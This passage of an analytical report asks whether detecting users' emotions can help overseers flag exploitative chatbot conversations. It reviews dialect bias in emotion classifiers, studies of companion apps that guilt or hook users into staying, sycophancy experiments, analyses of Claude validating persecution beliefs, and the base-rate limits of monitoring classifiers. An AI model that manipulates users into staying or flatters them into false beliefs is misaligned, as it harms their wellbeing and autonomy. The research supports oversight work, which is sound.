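Models don't always do better in English, though. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 480 items in Chinese and English. Some items tested whether a model could recognise an emotion that a character was holding back. In one, a senior colleague calls a junior's proposal immature, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior felt hurt, but the correct answer was dissatisfaction.

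All nine models, including the American ones, did better on these hidden emotions in Chinese than in English. GPT-5 scored 58 percent in Chinese and 32 percent in English. The psychologists involved work in Beijing, so the scenes may be less natural in English. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that a detector is most reliable in English.

### Dialects within one language

A company can avoid most of the language gap by analysing only English conversations, as OpenAI has done in its research, but that leaves other users unprotected. People also write English differently. Dorn and colleagues studied tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014, some in General American English and some with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They collected human labels for 875 tweets, using only labels from Black annotators fluent in the dialect for the AAVE tweets.

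SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, detected anger in 25 percent of the General American tweets that had none and in 60 percent of such tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). GPT-4o-mini made fewer of these errors overall, but it made them 2.8 times as often on AAVE tweets as on General American ones, and it missed joy four times as often. Part of the gap comes from swearing and reclaimed slurs, which influenced the models and the annotators from outside the community more than they influenced the Black annotators.

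Averaged over all emotions, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 0.57 on the AAVE tweets and 0.55 on the whole sample, and its recall was 0.69 and 0.70, respectively. A company that compared only these usual measures of accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the model treated both dialects alike.

The study is small and its tweets are old. Only three people labelled the AAVE tweets, and many had a single annotator. SpanEmo's error rates also depend on the very low score, 0.05, at which the researchers counted an emotion as present. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms in both dialects, though it might not close the gap between them.

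Detectors may also be less accurate for older people or autistic people, but this is hard to check. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (2024) points out that when emotion datasets include personal details, those details more often describe the annotators than the writers. Without details about the writers, nobody can calculate a detector's error rate for a particular group of writers.

### What one cut-off does to different groups

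SpanEmo's error rates show how using the same cut-off for everyone can over-flag one group. Suppose an overseer uses it to look for angry users in 1,000 messages in General American English and 1,000 in AAVE. In each set, 100 messages are angry, and SpanEmo flags 80 of them. It also flags 225 of the other 900 messages in General American English, so 26 percent of its flags are right. In AAVE it flags 540 of the other 900, and only 13 percent of its flags are right. Calm users who write in AAVE would be more than twice as likely to have someone review their conversations as calm users who write in General American English.

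The opposite error is easier to overlook. The next table uses three invented groups of 1,000 users, each with 100 distressed users. A detector scores distress from 0 to 10, and scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. Open writers average 7 when distressed and 4 otherwise. Restrained writers feel the same but score 1.5 points lower, averaging 5.5 when distressed and 2.5 otherwise. The third group writes in a language the detector handles poorly, so its distressed users average 4.5 and the others 4.

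| Invented group | Cut-off | Distressed users found (of 100) | Others flagged (of 900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 75 | 82 | 48% |
| Restrained | 6 | 37 | 9 | 80% |
| Restrained | 4.5 | 75 | 82 | 48% |
| Badly read language | 6 | 16 | 82 | 16% |
| Badly read language | 3.5 | 75 | 568 | 12% |

With a single cut-off of 6, the detector finds twice as many distressed users among the open writers as among the restrained ones, where it misses 63 of 100. Yet a larger share of its flags are correct in the restrained group, so a company that checked only its flags would think the detector worked best there. Flagged conversations don't include the missed users, so the company would have to ask a random sample of users in each group how they felt.

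A separate cut-off completely solves the problem for restrained writers, because their scores are merely shifted. It does little for the language in which the detector performs poorly, because those scores lack information needed to tell distressed users from others. Lowering the cut-off for that language finds 75 distressed users, but it also flags nearly two thirds of everyone else.

Separate cut-offs also require the company to know which group a user belongs to. It would usually have to guess from the user's writing, and Dorn and colleagues stress that many Black Americans don't use AAVE, while some people who aren't Black American do. A user may also switch between dialects within one conversation.

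### Labels from the community, cultural notes and demographic prompts

Retraining a model on labels from the people concerned has the best evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-27B, and its accuracy rose from 39 to 77 percent for Chinese speakers and from 38 to 62 percent for Arabic speakers. Some of that gain may come from learning which answers each group gives most often. But the retrained model also improved on CEDAR's picture scenes, which it had not trained on. Its accuracy there rose from 29 to 43 percent across the same three languages, though it was still wrong more often than right.

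Training a model on a community's writing seems to help less than using emotion labels from its members. Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on texts such as oral histories and folk tales. Latimer wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often in AAVE as in General American English, compared with 2.8 times for the original model.

Local labels still record how a community would read a message, or how its typical member would react, and individuals differ. Speakers of the same language showed low agreement about the artworks, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.31 in each group. A shared background doesn't guarantee a good reading either, since strangers who resembled the author did only slightly better in Li and colleagues' study.

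Companies can't always retrain the model they use, so Chen and colleagues also tried adding notes about cultural associations to the prompt, such as what the moon suggests to Chinese viewers. This raised GPT-5.5's score from 44 to 53 percent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 48 to 54. However, about half of the benefit may not depend on the notes describing the right culture, since Qwen3.6-27B improved from 45 to 56 percent with the correct notes and to 50 percent with notes about the wrong culture.

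The simplest remedy is to tell the model who the user is, but it has the weakest results. Belay and colleagues write that naming the country improved GPT-4's accuracy on Hindi questions by 21 points, but their tables show accuracy of 40 percent with the country named and 41 percent without. Li and colleagues added each writer's age, gender and race to the prompt, and the typical F1 score stayed at 0.4.

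Studies of other subjective judgements have similar findings, with some exceptions. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested seven models on seven datasets and found that demographic details can improve results. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) found no consistent improvement in predicting how different groups rate offensiveness and politeness. According to earlier research summarised in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), rewording the prompt changes a model's answers more than adding someone's age or gender does.

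*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that demographic details had little effect on average. It also cites evidence that a person's past ratings predict their next ones better than their demographic group does. If the same holds for users' emotions, a company would do better to compare each user's messages with their earlier ones than to guess their culture, but it would have to keep an emotional record of every user.

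## Does exploitation show in the user's emotions?

Even a detector that perfectly identified every user's emotions, in any language or dialect, could find exploitative conversations only if the third premise were true, that users feel differently in these conversations than in harmless ones. Whether they do depends partly on what manipulation and exploitation are.

### What makes influence manipulative

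On one view, manipulation is hidden influence that steers a person's decision without their noticing. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have applied this idea to websites and apps. It fits a companion app that works out when a user is loneliest and sends its offers then, but fits a guilt trip less well, because a chatbot that begs a user to stay hides very little.

Other philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, so the person acts without weighing anything up. A subliminal image would be a clear example. But a user who stays because a companion claims to be lonely has weighed a reason, even if a bad one.

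Manipulation might instead be a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle, who developed one version of this view, argues that a manipulator tries to lead someone into a mistake, which can be a false belief, a misguided desire or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Guilt about closing an app would be such an emotion, because the user has abandoned nobody. This view is the most favorable to emotion detection because it makes some emotions part of the manipulation itself. Yet a detector would show only that the user feels guilty, not whether the guilt fits. It would also find guilt in someone who tells a chatbot that they forgot their mother's birthday, when feeling guilty is appropriate.

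Some accounts treat manipulation as pressure that makes refusing unpleasant but stops short of a threat. Nagging, sulking and guilt trips fit this description, but flattery doesn't, because it makes agreeing more pleasant. Accounts based only on trickery or only on pressure each miss some clear cases, so some philosophers count both as manipulation.

Philosophers usually define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, often of a weakness or a need. Alan Wertheimer pointed out that people can agree to it and even gain from it. If a tow-truck driver charges a motorist stranded in a blizzard ten times the usual price, he exploits her, yet she may mainly feel relief.

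All these accounts concern how the influence works or whether the bargain is fair, and the person's feelings can't determine either. Researchers who study chatbots use similar definitions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) look for messages that invoke a specific emotion such as guilt, come after the user has clearly signalled a wish to leave, and exploit emotional vulnerability to pressure the user to stay. A message can meet this definition even if the user doesn't feel the emotion it invokes.

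In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) study a broader harm they call situational disempowerment. Under their definition, which doesn't mention feelings, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values.

### Four users and a perfect detector

The table describes four invented conversations and what a perfect detector would report for each. The last column gives a second conversation in which the user feels the same but the verdict is the opposite.

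| Invented conversation | Perfect detector | Harmful? | Same emotion, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widow describes her husband's last week. The chatbot asks about him and suggests that she call her sister. | Deep sadness | No | A widow is just as sad, and her companion app offers to imitate her husband if she upgrades tonight. |
| A man's plan for a café leaves out the rent. The chatbot calls it brilliant, and he quits his job. | Delight | Yes | A man with a sound plan gets honest praise. |
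| A student says goodnight, and her companion accuses her of abandoning it. | Annoyance | Yes | A student is annoyed because the chatbot won't write her essay. |
| A man consults the chatbot before every meal, email and phone call, and has tried to stop. Tonight he asks what to cook. | Calm | Yes | A man who rarely uses the chatbot asks what to cook. |

An overseer who flagged distress would pick out the widow, who is getting good support, and miss both the café owner and the man asking about dinner. Flagging delight would catch the café owner, but also everyone who shares good news. Choosing a different emotion doesn't help, because each emotion in the table occurs in both a harmless and a harmful conversation.

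Tracking how emotions change during a conversation has the same problem. The café owner goes from worried to delighted when the chatbot praises his plan, but so does someone whose plan is good. To tell them apart, the overseer has to check whether the plan includes the rent, and the emotion score adds very little after that.

These examples show only that emotion and exploitation can each occur without the other. We need experiments and records of real conversations to find out how often that happens.

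### When a companion won't let people leave

De Freitas and colleagues studied the moment when someone tries to end a chat with a companion app. People often say goodbye to chatbots as they would to a person. In three datasets of real conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 percent contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the average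 to 31.2 percent.

No user's emotions went into these figures, because GPT-4o wrote the users' messages. The researchers identified the manipulation entirely from the chatbots' replies.

To test how such replies affect people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4-based companion called Jessie, then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Afterwards they rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative lines, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

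The table combines results from the app test and both experiments. For each tactic, the pushback column covers 50 conversations in which the person wrote back.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Discomfort or pushback | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.2 | – | 46 |
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 6% | 48 |
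| Emotional neglect: leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.9 | 21% | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: questions that demand an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 11% | 60 |
| Fear of missing out: a hint of something worth staying for | 16% | 3.6 | 4% | 43 |
| Coercive restraint: the user can't go without permission | 13% | 1.6 | 33% | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares in the apps add up to 107 percent, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

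All five tactics the researchers tested kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The most effective was fear of missing out, in which Jessie said it wanted to tell the user one more thing before they went. People stayed an average of 98 seconds after this line, compared with 16 seconds after the neutral farewell. This tactic also gave people the least reason to complain. In the conversations the researchers read, everyone who replied to the line showed curiosity, and very few showed discomfort. In the separate experiment, people who read it were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral farewell.

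In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the same hook raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57. A perfect detector of curiosity would therefore register a real difference. But a good history lesson also makes people curious, so the overseer would still have to find out what caused the curiosity.

Guilt didn't explain why people stayed after any of Jessie's lines, even the one for emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Enjoyment didn't explain it either. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer, probably because they wrote back briefly to complain.

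These explanations are less certain than the finding that the tactics keep people chatting. The researchers randomly assigned the tactics but not the feelings, which people rated only after the conversation ended. Guilt may also take longer than a 15-minute conversation to develop. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might feel much worse about leaving.

People who wanted to leave often stayed polite. In the conversations where people wrote back, 75 percent repeated that they were leaving and 43 percent replied politely, while only 15 percent showed discomfort or pushed back. Even when Jessie pretended to grab the user by the arm, 44 percent were polite, and one person offered to talk again after 8 pm. This weakens the fallback argument that a detector needs to pick up only outward expression. Some people who left without replying may have been angry, but a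 text detector would have had nothing from them to analyse.

Asking readers directly whether the lines were manipulative worked better than any of these signs. They rated all five tactics, including fear of missing out, as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, though the question itself may have made them suspicious. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary of the work, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they notice manipulative intent. If so, the appeal to curiosity works best on users who haven't noticed the manipulation, and they have little reason to be upset.

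### Flattery that people rate highly

Sycophancy seems even less likely to upset people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute, such as a quarrel with relatives. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

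In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the model was told to treat one group's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and to do the opposite for the other group. The flattering model sided with users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, so the experiment didn't depend on an unusually sycophantic chatbot.

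After the flattering chat, people rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and they were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read flattering ones.

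Yet people rated the flattering replies roughly 9 to 15 percent higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chats they also trusted the flattering model more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants how they felt, so these ratings are only indirect evidence about emotion, but people who praise an adviser and plan to come back are unlikely to be upset with it. People the chatbot criticised probably felt worse. A detector of negative emotion might therefore flag the conversations that left people more willing to apologise and miss those that left them more sure of themselves.

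The chatbot's tone is also a poor guide to exploitation. In one experiment, replies in a warm, human-like style and replies in a neutral style did not differ significantly in their effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which suggests that a cool, balanced tone can make flattery more persuasive.

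The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. The participants also had only one conversation each, so the results don't show what months of flattery would do. Neither limitation makes the third premise much more plausible, because people still preferred the replies that left them less willing to make amends.

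### A better mood in real conversations

Companies can already measure mood across very large numbers of conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers 131,484 conversations in which people sought things like advice, counselling or company. In conversations with at least six user messages, a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared the first three with the last three on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Users typically ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic saw no clear downward spirals and found this reassuring.

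This is somewhat reassuring, because a chatbot that regularly made people miserable should have produced a different result. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that the improvement was small and that the most common result was no change. The company points out that people may describe a problem at the start and then discuss it in more neutral language. Someone could also become more positive by the end because the chatbot flattered them or confirmed a false belief they were fond of.

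A user's tone can differ greatly from their wellbeing. The model scoring sentiment was instructed to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" would count as positive. That makes sense for a study of tone, but an overseer who used the same score to find people at risk would conclude that this user was doing well.

Anthropic states that it measured expressed language rather than emotional states, and that it hadn't studied emotional dependence or the reinforcement of delusions. It could hardly have found dependence, since the sample had barely more than one conversation per user.

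Sharma and McCain, who also work at Anthropic, looked for harm more directly in a study with two outside researchers. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or does next. According to Anthropic's summary, the potential for distortion was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

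Sycophantic validation was the most common risk to users' beliefs. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users mostly sought such answers and then built on them.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions. This fits what Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments.

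Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it. One of the summaries includes the quote "It wasn't me." But the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, which partly explains the low ratings. Users who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to be acting on them, still gave above-average ratings. Regret can therefore reveal some harm, but only after the user has sent the message, and users who go on believing the chatbot may never feel it.

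User ratings measure feelings only roughly, and the people who give them may not be typical. Claude's judgements of harm are also rough. More than 95 percent of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a case that Claude rated moderate might seem mild to a person. Even so, a company that tried to find harmful conversations in these data by looking for unhappy users would tend to check the wrong conversations.

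### What distress and anger can indicate

Emotion is still worth attention because exploiting someone usually means taking advantage of a weakness or a need, and distress often points to one. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential and signs of actual disempowerment were both more common among more vulnerable users. An overseer who can review only a few conversations could reasonably start with those of people in distress.

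Vulnerability is broader than distress, though. The researchers counted isolation, bereavement and loss of housing as well as emotional crises, and a lonely person can be calm. Many vulnerable people also get harmless or helpful answers. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, while at most about 1 in 700 showed severe disempowerment potential of any kind. Even if all of the latter involved severely vulnerable users, more than half of the conversations with such users would have no severe disempowerment potential.

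Anger can be a more specific sign of exploitation, especially when the user directs it at the chatbot. "Are you threatening me?" one person asked after Jessie pretended to grab them. Such anger straight after a goodbye is a good reason to read the chatbot's last message. But people also get angry with chatbots for giving wrong answers or refusing requests, and some arrive already angry at a boss or former partner. The overseer has to read the chatbot's messages to find the cause, and software that looks for manipulative tactics can check those messages without waiting for the user to get angry.

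Dependence may show most clearly when something interrupts the user's access. Among users who relied heavily on Claude, Sharma and colleagues found some who were distressed about message limits or losing a conversation, and others who asked it whether to shower or eat first. A dependent user might seem calm for weeks and then panic during an outage, so an overseer would learn more from changes in their use over time than from their mood on an ordinary day.

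It is therefore reasonable to check whether a distressed user needs help, whether or not the chatbot has done anything wrong. It is much riskier for a company to assume that calm or happy users are safe, because it would overlook people whom a chatbot had flattered into a bad decision. Many of those people would give the conversation a thumbs up.

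## From statistics on many users to a flag on one conversation

Even if exploited users show some emotional sign more often than other users, an overseer would still need the fourth premise, that enough flags are right to justify acting on one person's conversation. The best-documented system for testing this premise is EmoClassifiersV1, a set of LLM judges that Phang and colleagues built to study how people use ChatGPT. They published its prompts, ran about 36 million automated classifications and compared some of the results with users' survey answers.

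### How the EmoClassifiers work

The system has 25 prompts, each with a single question for a language model. Five broad prompts cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other twenty are narrower and cover specific signs. Twelve of these are about the user's messages, such as whether they contain affectionate language or a request for comfort. Six are about the chatbot's messages, such as whether they contain a pet name or a claim to be sentient. The other two are about a user's message together with the reply.

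A conversation goes through the system in five steps:

1. A language filter removes it if it isn't in English.
2. The model answers the five broad prompts about the conversation as a whole.
3. Each narrow prompt belongs to one or more of the broad ones. If the model said yes to at least one of those, it goes on to the narrow prompt. Otherwise the system records a no without asking.
4. The model answers yes, no or unsure for each message or exchange, and uses the earlier messages only as context.
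5. A single yes marks the whole conversation.

The broad prompts save computation because most conversations have little emotional content, but they can also cause cues to be missed. If a chatbot calls someone "honey" in an otherwise dry conversation about tax, the model may output "no" for every relevant broad prompt, and the check for pet names is then never run. Phang and colleagues analyzed real ChatGPT traffic with a variant that judged each conversation in one query, so the rule about a single yes mattered mainly in their experiment.

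The EmoClassifiers detect affective cues rather than emotions, despite their name. Most of the prompts are about what the user or the chatbot does. Someone can ask for comfort while fairly calm, or feel miserable and ask for nothing. The judge's job is easier than an emotion detector's because it doesn't have to infer a hidden feeling.

The cues are still open to interpretation. One example of affectionate language in the prompts is "Thank you for being here", which may be plain politeness. The prompt for distress when the chatbot is unavailable also covers frustration when it fails to serve the user's purpose, so the model could count someone annoyed about broken code as distressed. Other instructions prevent mistakes, such as the one telling the model to ignore any story the user wants help writing. The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, but their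 paper doesn't report precision or recall.

### What the cues revealed about groups

Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on transcripts of spoken conversations with ChatGPT. They followed a random sample of voice users and a group of "power users", who had each been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. About 6,000 power users held more than 80 percent of their conversations in English. For most cues, most of these people triggered the classifier in less than 1 percent of their conversations, or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

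This finding is useful because an average over all users would hide the small group. The classifiers' results also partly matched what people said about themselves. About 400 power users had answered a survey asking whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. The table shows how often three of the cues appeared in their conversations.

| "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" | User is affectionate | User seeks support | Chatbot uses a pet name |
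|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 15.0% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| Disagree | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |
| Neither | 20.3% | 16.6% | 2.7% |
| Agree | 24.6% | 22.0% | 4.2% |
| Strongly agree | 26.6% | 21.4% | 11.2% |

Comparisons between groups can mislead, though. In an early analysis of nearly 400,000 conversations, most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. When the researchers randomly assigned 981 people to voice or text for 28 days, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more cues, and the text version of the chatbot showed more cues of its own than either voice version.

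The same experiment compared two voice personalities. The researchers told one to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and the other to be "formal, composed, and efficient". The engaging voice showed more affective cues than the neutral one, but its users didn't clearly show more than the neutral voice's users. This is a problem for monitoring a chatbot through its users' emotions, because a company could make the chatbot noticeably more engaging with little change in what users say. The engaging voice may still have affected users, but the effect may have been too small for these classifiers to detect or may not have appeared in words.

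### Why a group difference doesn't identify a person

Despite the survey result, affectionate language may do little to identify people who see ChatGPT as a friend. Suppose one user in ten strongly agrees that ChatGPT is a friend, the other nine strongly disagree, and everyone has the same number of conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, 1,000 would come from the first group, and 266 of those would contain affectionate language. The other 9,000 would include 1,350 with affectionate language. An overseer who picked an affectionate conversation would have a 16 percent chance of finding someone who considers ChatGPT a friend, compared with 10 percent for a conversation picked at random.

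Pet names are a better signal. On the same assumptions, 61 percent of the conversations in which the chatbot uses one would belong to people who see it as a friend. But 89 percent of that group's conversations contain no pet name, so the overseer would miss them. The figures are also rough, because only about 400 people are divided among the five answers.

Tracking one person over many conversations gives more information, but group averages don't show how much individuals differ. An average of 15 percent could mean that everyone is affectionate in 15 percent of their conversations, or that a few people are affectionate in nearly all of theirs and the rest in none. The second is probably closer to the truth because the cues are so concentrated. Some people who firmly deny that ChatGPT is their friend may still thank it warmly every day.

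Considering a chatbot a friend isn't a harm either, so an overseer would need further evidence that the chatbot was exploiting the friendship. Phang and colleagues don't claim their classifiers can do any of this. They offer the results as descriptive statistics, "rather than a high-precision description of individual interactions".

### Why most flags for rare cases are wrong

Even a much better detector has trouble with rare cases. Its precision depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, which is the share of conversations that really are exploitative; the recall *r*; and the false-positive rate *f*, which is the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags. The correct flags make up *b* × *r* of all conversations, and the false ones make up (1 − *b*) × *f*, so:

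precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is exploitative, and a detector finds 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 exploitative ones and wrongly flag 49,950 of the other 999,000. Only 900 of its 50,850 flags would be right, a precision of 1.8 percent. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is realistic, since it is close to the rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude.

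One remedy is to check every flag a second time. If the second check is as good as the first and its errors are independent, it keeps 810 of the 900 correct flags and about 2,500 of the 49,950 false ones. Precision rises to 24 percent, but recall falls from 90 to 81 percent. The next table shows how much these results depend on the base rate and on whether the errors are independent. The last column assumes the second check repeats half of the first one's false flags.

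| Base rate | One check | Two independent checks | Second check repeats half of the false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 94% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

Based on the first row, another remedy would be to run the detector only where exploitation is common. If 1 in 20 conversations in a group of very heavy users were exploitative, half of the flags in that group would be correct. But the overseer would ignore everyone outside the group, including a new user who gives up a job after one flattering conversation.

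A detector could also make fewer false flags. For half of its flags to be right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 1,100 harmless conversations. That is possible, since most conversations with chatbots are about work, and a reasonable detector would not flag a request for a soup recipe. A flat false-flag rate of 5 percent may therefore be too pessimistic.

The remaining mistakes would fall mostly on people who had emotional but harmless conversations. According to Anthropic, 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude involve things like emotional support, advice or companionship. Suppose all the exploitative conversations are among these, and the detector flags nothing outside this group but wrongly flags one in five of the harmless conversations within it. Its precision would be 14 percent, and it would wrongly flag 5,600 of every million conversations.

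The pool of personal conversations may be larger on other services. Users seek life advice in about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations, according to an internal OpenAI document that the *New York Times* described in November 2026 (summarised in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, Faisal, 2026). Nearly half of these conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. The life-advice category is broader than Anthropic's, so the two percentages don't show that ChatGPT's users are more emotional.

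Judges do make this kind of mistake on real conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers had a language model sort conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into asking, doing and expressing, then labelled 194 of them by hand. The model found most of the conversations that people had labelled "expressing", but its precision was lower because it also gave that label to ordinary requests that included personal or emotional details. For example, a model could label "I'm so stressed, please fix my CV" as expressing, even though the user is asking for help with a CV.

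### Why tests on troubled users look better

Developers often test a detector on conversations that contain many of the cases they want to find, because a random sample might contain none. Precision measured on those conversations doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A Gemini 3 model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each of 28 descriptions. For the descriptions about harm, the researchers counted only scores of 9 or 10 as matches, to keep false flags low.

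Moore and colleagues then read the flagged messages in the most serious categories. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85 percent) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62 percent). So even with a strict cut-off, and in the records of people who had suffered serious harm, more than a third of the flags for violent thoughts were wrong. They say they built the tool to describe these conversations, not to detect delusional conversations in general.

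A related study, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), reports precision and recall for a judge that looked for messages endorsing a delusion. On users' messages, the judge had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80 when compared with the most common answer of three human raters. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.53.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the judge's precision on ordinary traffic. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 15.5 percent of users' messages showed delusional thinking. If the judge's test messages had the same share, 155 of every 1,000 were delusional, and the judge found 124 of them. A precision of 0.67 means that it also flagged about 61 of the other 845, a false-positive rate of 7.2 percent. If only 1 in 1,000 messages were delusional, the same judge's precision would fall from 67 percent to about 1 percent. The real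 test sample may have had a different mix, and ordinary messages may be easier to classify, so this estimate shows only the direction and rough size of the drop.

### When the second check repeats the first one's mistakes

The calculation requires the two checks to be independent, meaning that if the first wrongly flags a harmless conversation, the second is no more likely to flag that conversation than any other harmless one. Two language models often fail this condition. For example, if a user pastes in a moving essay about depression, both may mistake it for the user's account of their own depression.

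*Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) shows that language models can agree closely with one another and still differ from people. Three models and three people labelled the emotions in passages of narrative text. All three models gave the same label 85 percent of the time, while all three people did so 63 percent of the time. But the models' majority label matched the people's in only 58 percent of cases. The match rose to 66 percent on passages where all three models agreed, so an overseer who relied only on unanimous labels would still have differed from the human majority on about a third of those passages.

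Agreement among models may be even less helpful for the emotions that overseers care about. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) tested several models on dialogue and accepted any label that at least one human annotator had chosen. The models mostly agreed on neutral and positive emotions, and they still had difficulty with rarer emotions.

Neither study measured how often a second model repeats a false flag for exploitation. The table assumes a rate of one half, which lowers precision from 24 to 3 percent, so precision depends heavily on this rate. A second check helps more if it uses different evidence. For example, a reviewer could look at what the chatbot said or ask the user what happened, instead of having another model read the same message for the same emotion.

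### Long conversations collect false flags

The rule that one positive message marks a whole conversation also causes many false alarms in long conversations. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages and that its errors are independent. It would then mark about 87 percent of harmless conversations with 200 messages (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and about 18 percent of those with 20 messages. To mark no more than 5 percent of the harmless 200-message conversations, it could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless message in 3,900.

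People who rely heavily on a chatbot tend to have long conversations, so a detector that made random mistakes would flag these users more often than others even if nothing was wrong. The result would look like evidence that heavy use is harmful.

Phang and colleagues noticed this bias and tested a correction. They suppose that a standard conversation has *K* messages and ask how often a random sample of *K* messages from the longer conversation would include at least one that the classifier flagged. If *m* of its *N* messages have a flag, the score is:

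score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. With a standard length of 20, one flagged message out of 200 gives a score of 0.10 instead of 1, and three give 0.27. When the researchers rescored their experiment this way, the heaviest users still showed more cues, though the gap shrank somewhat.

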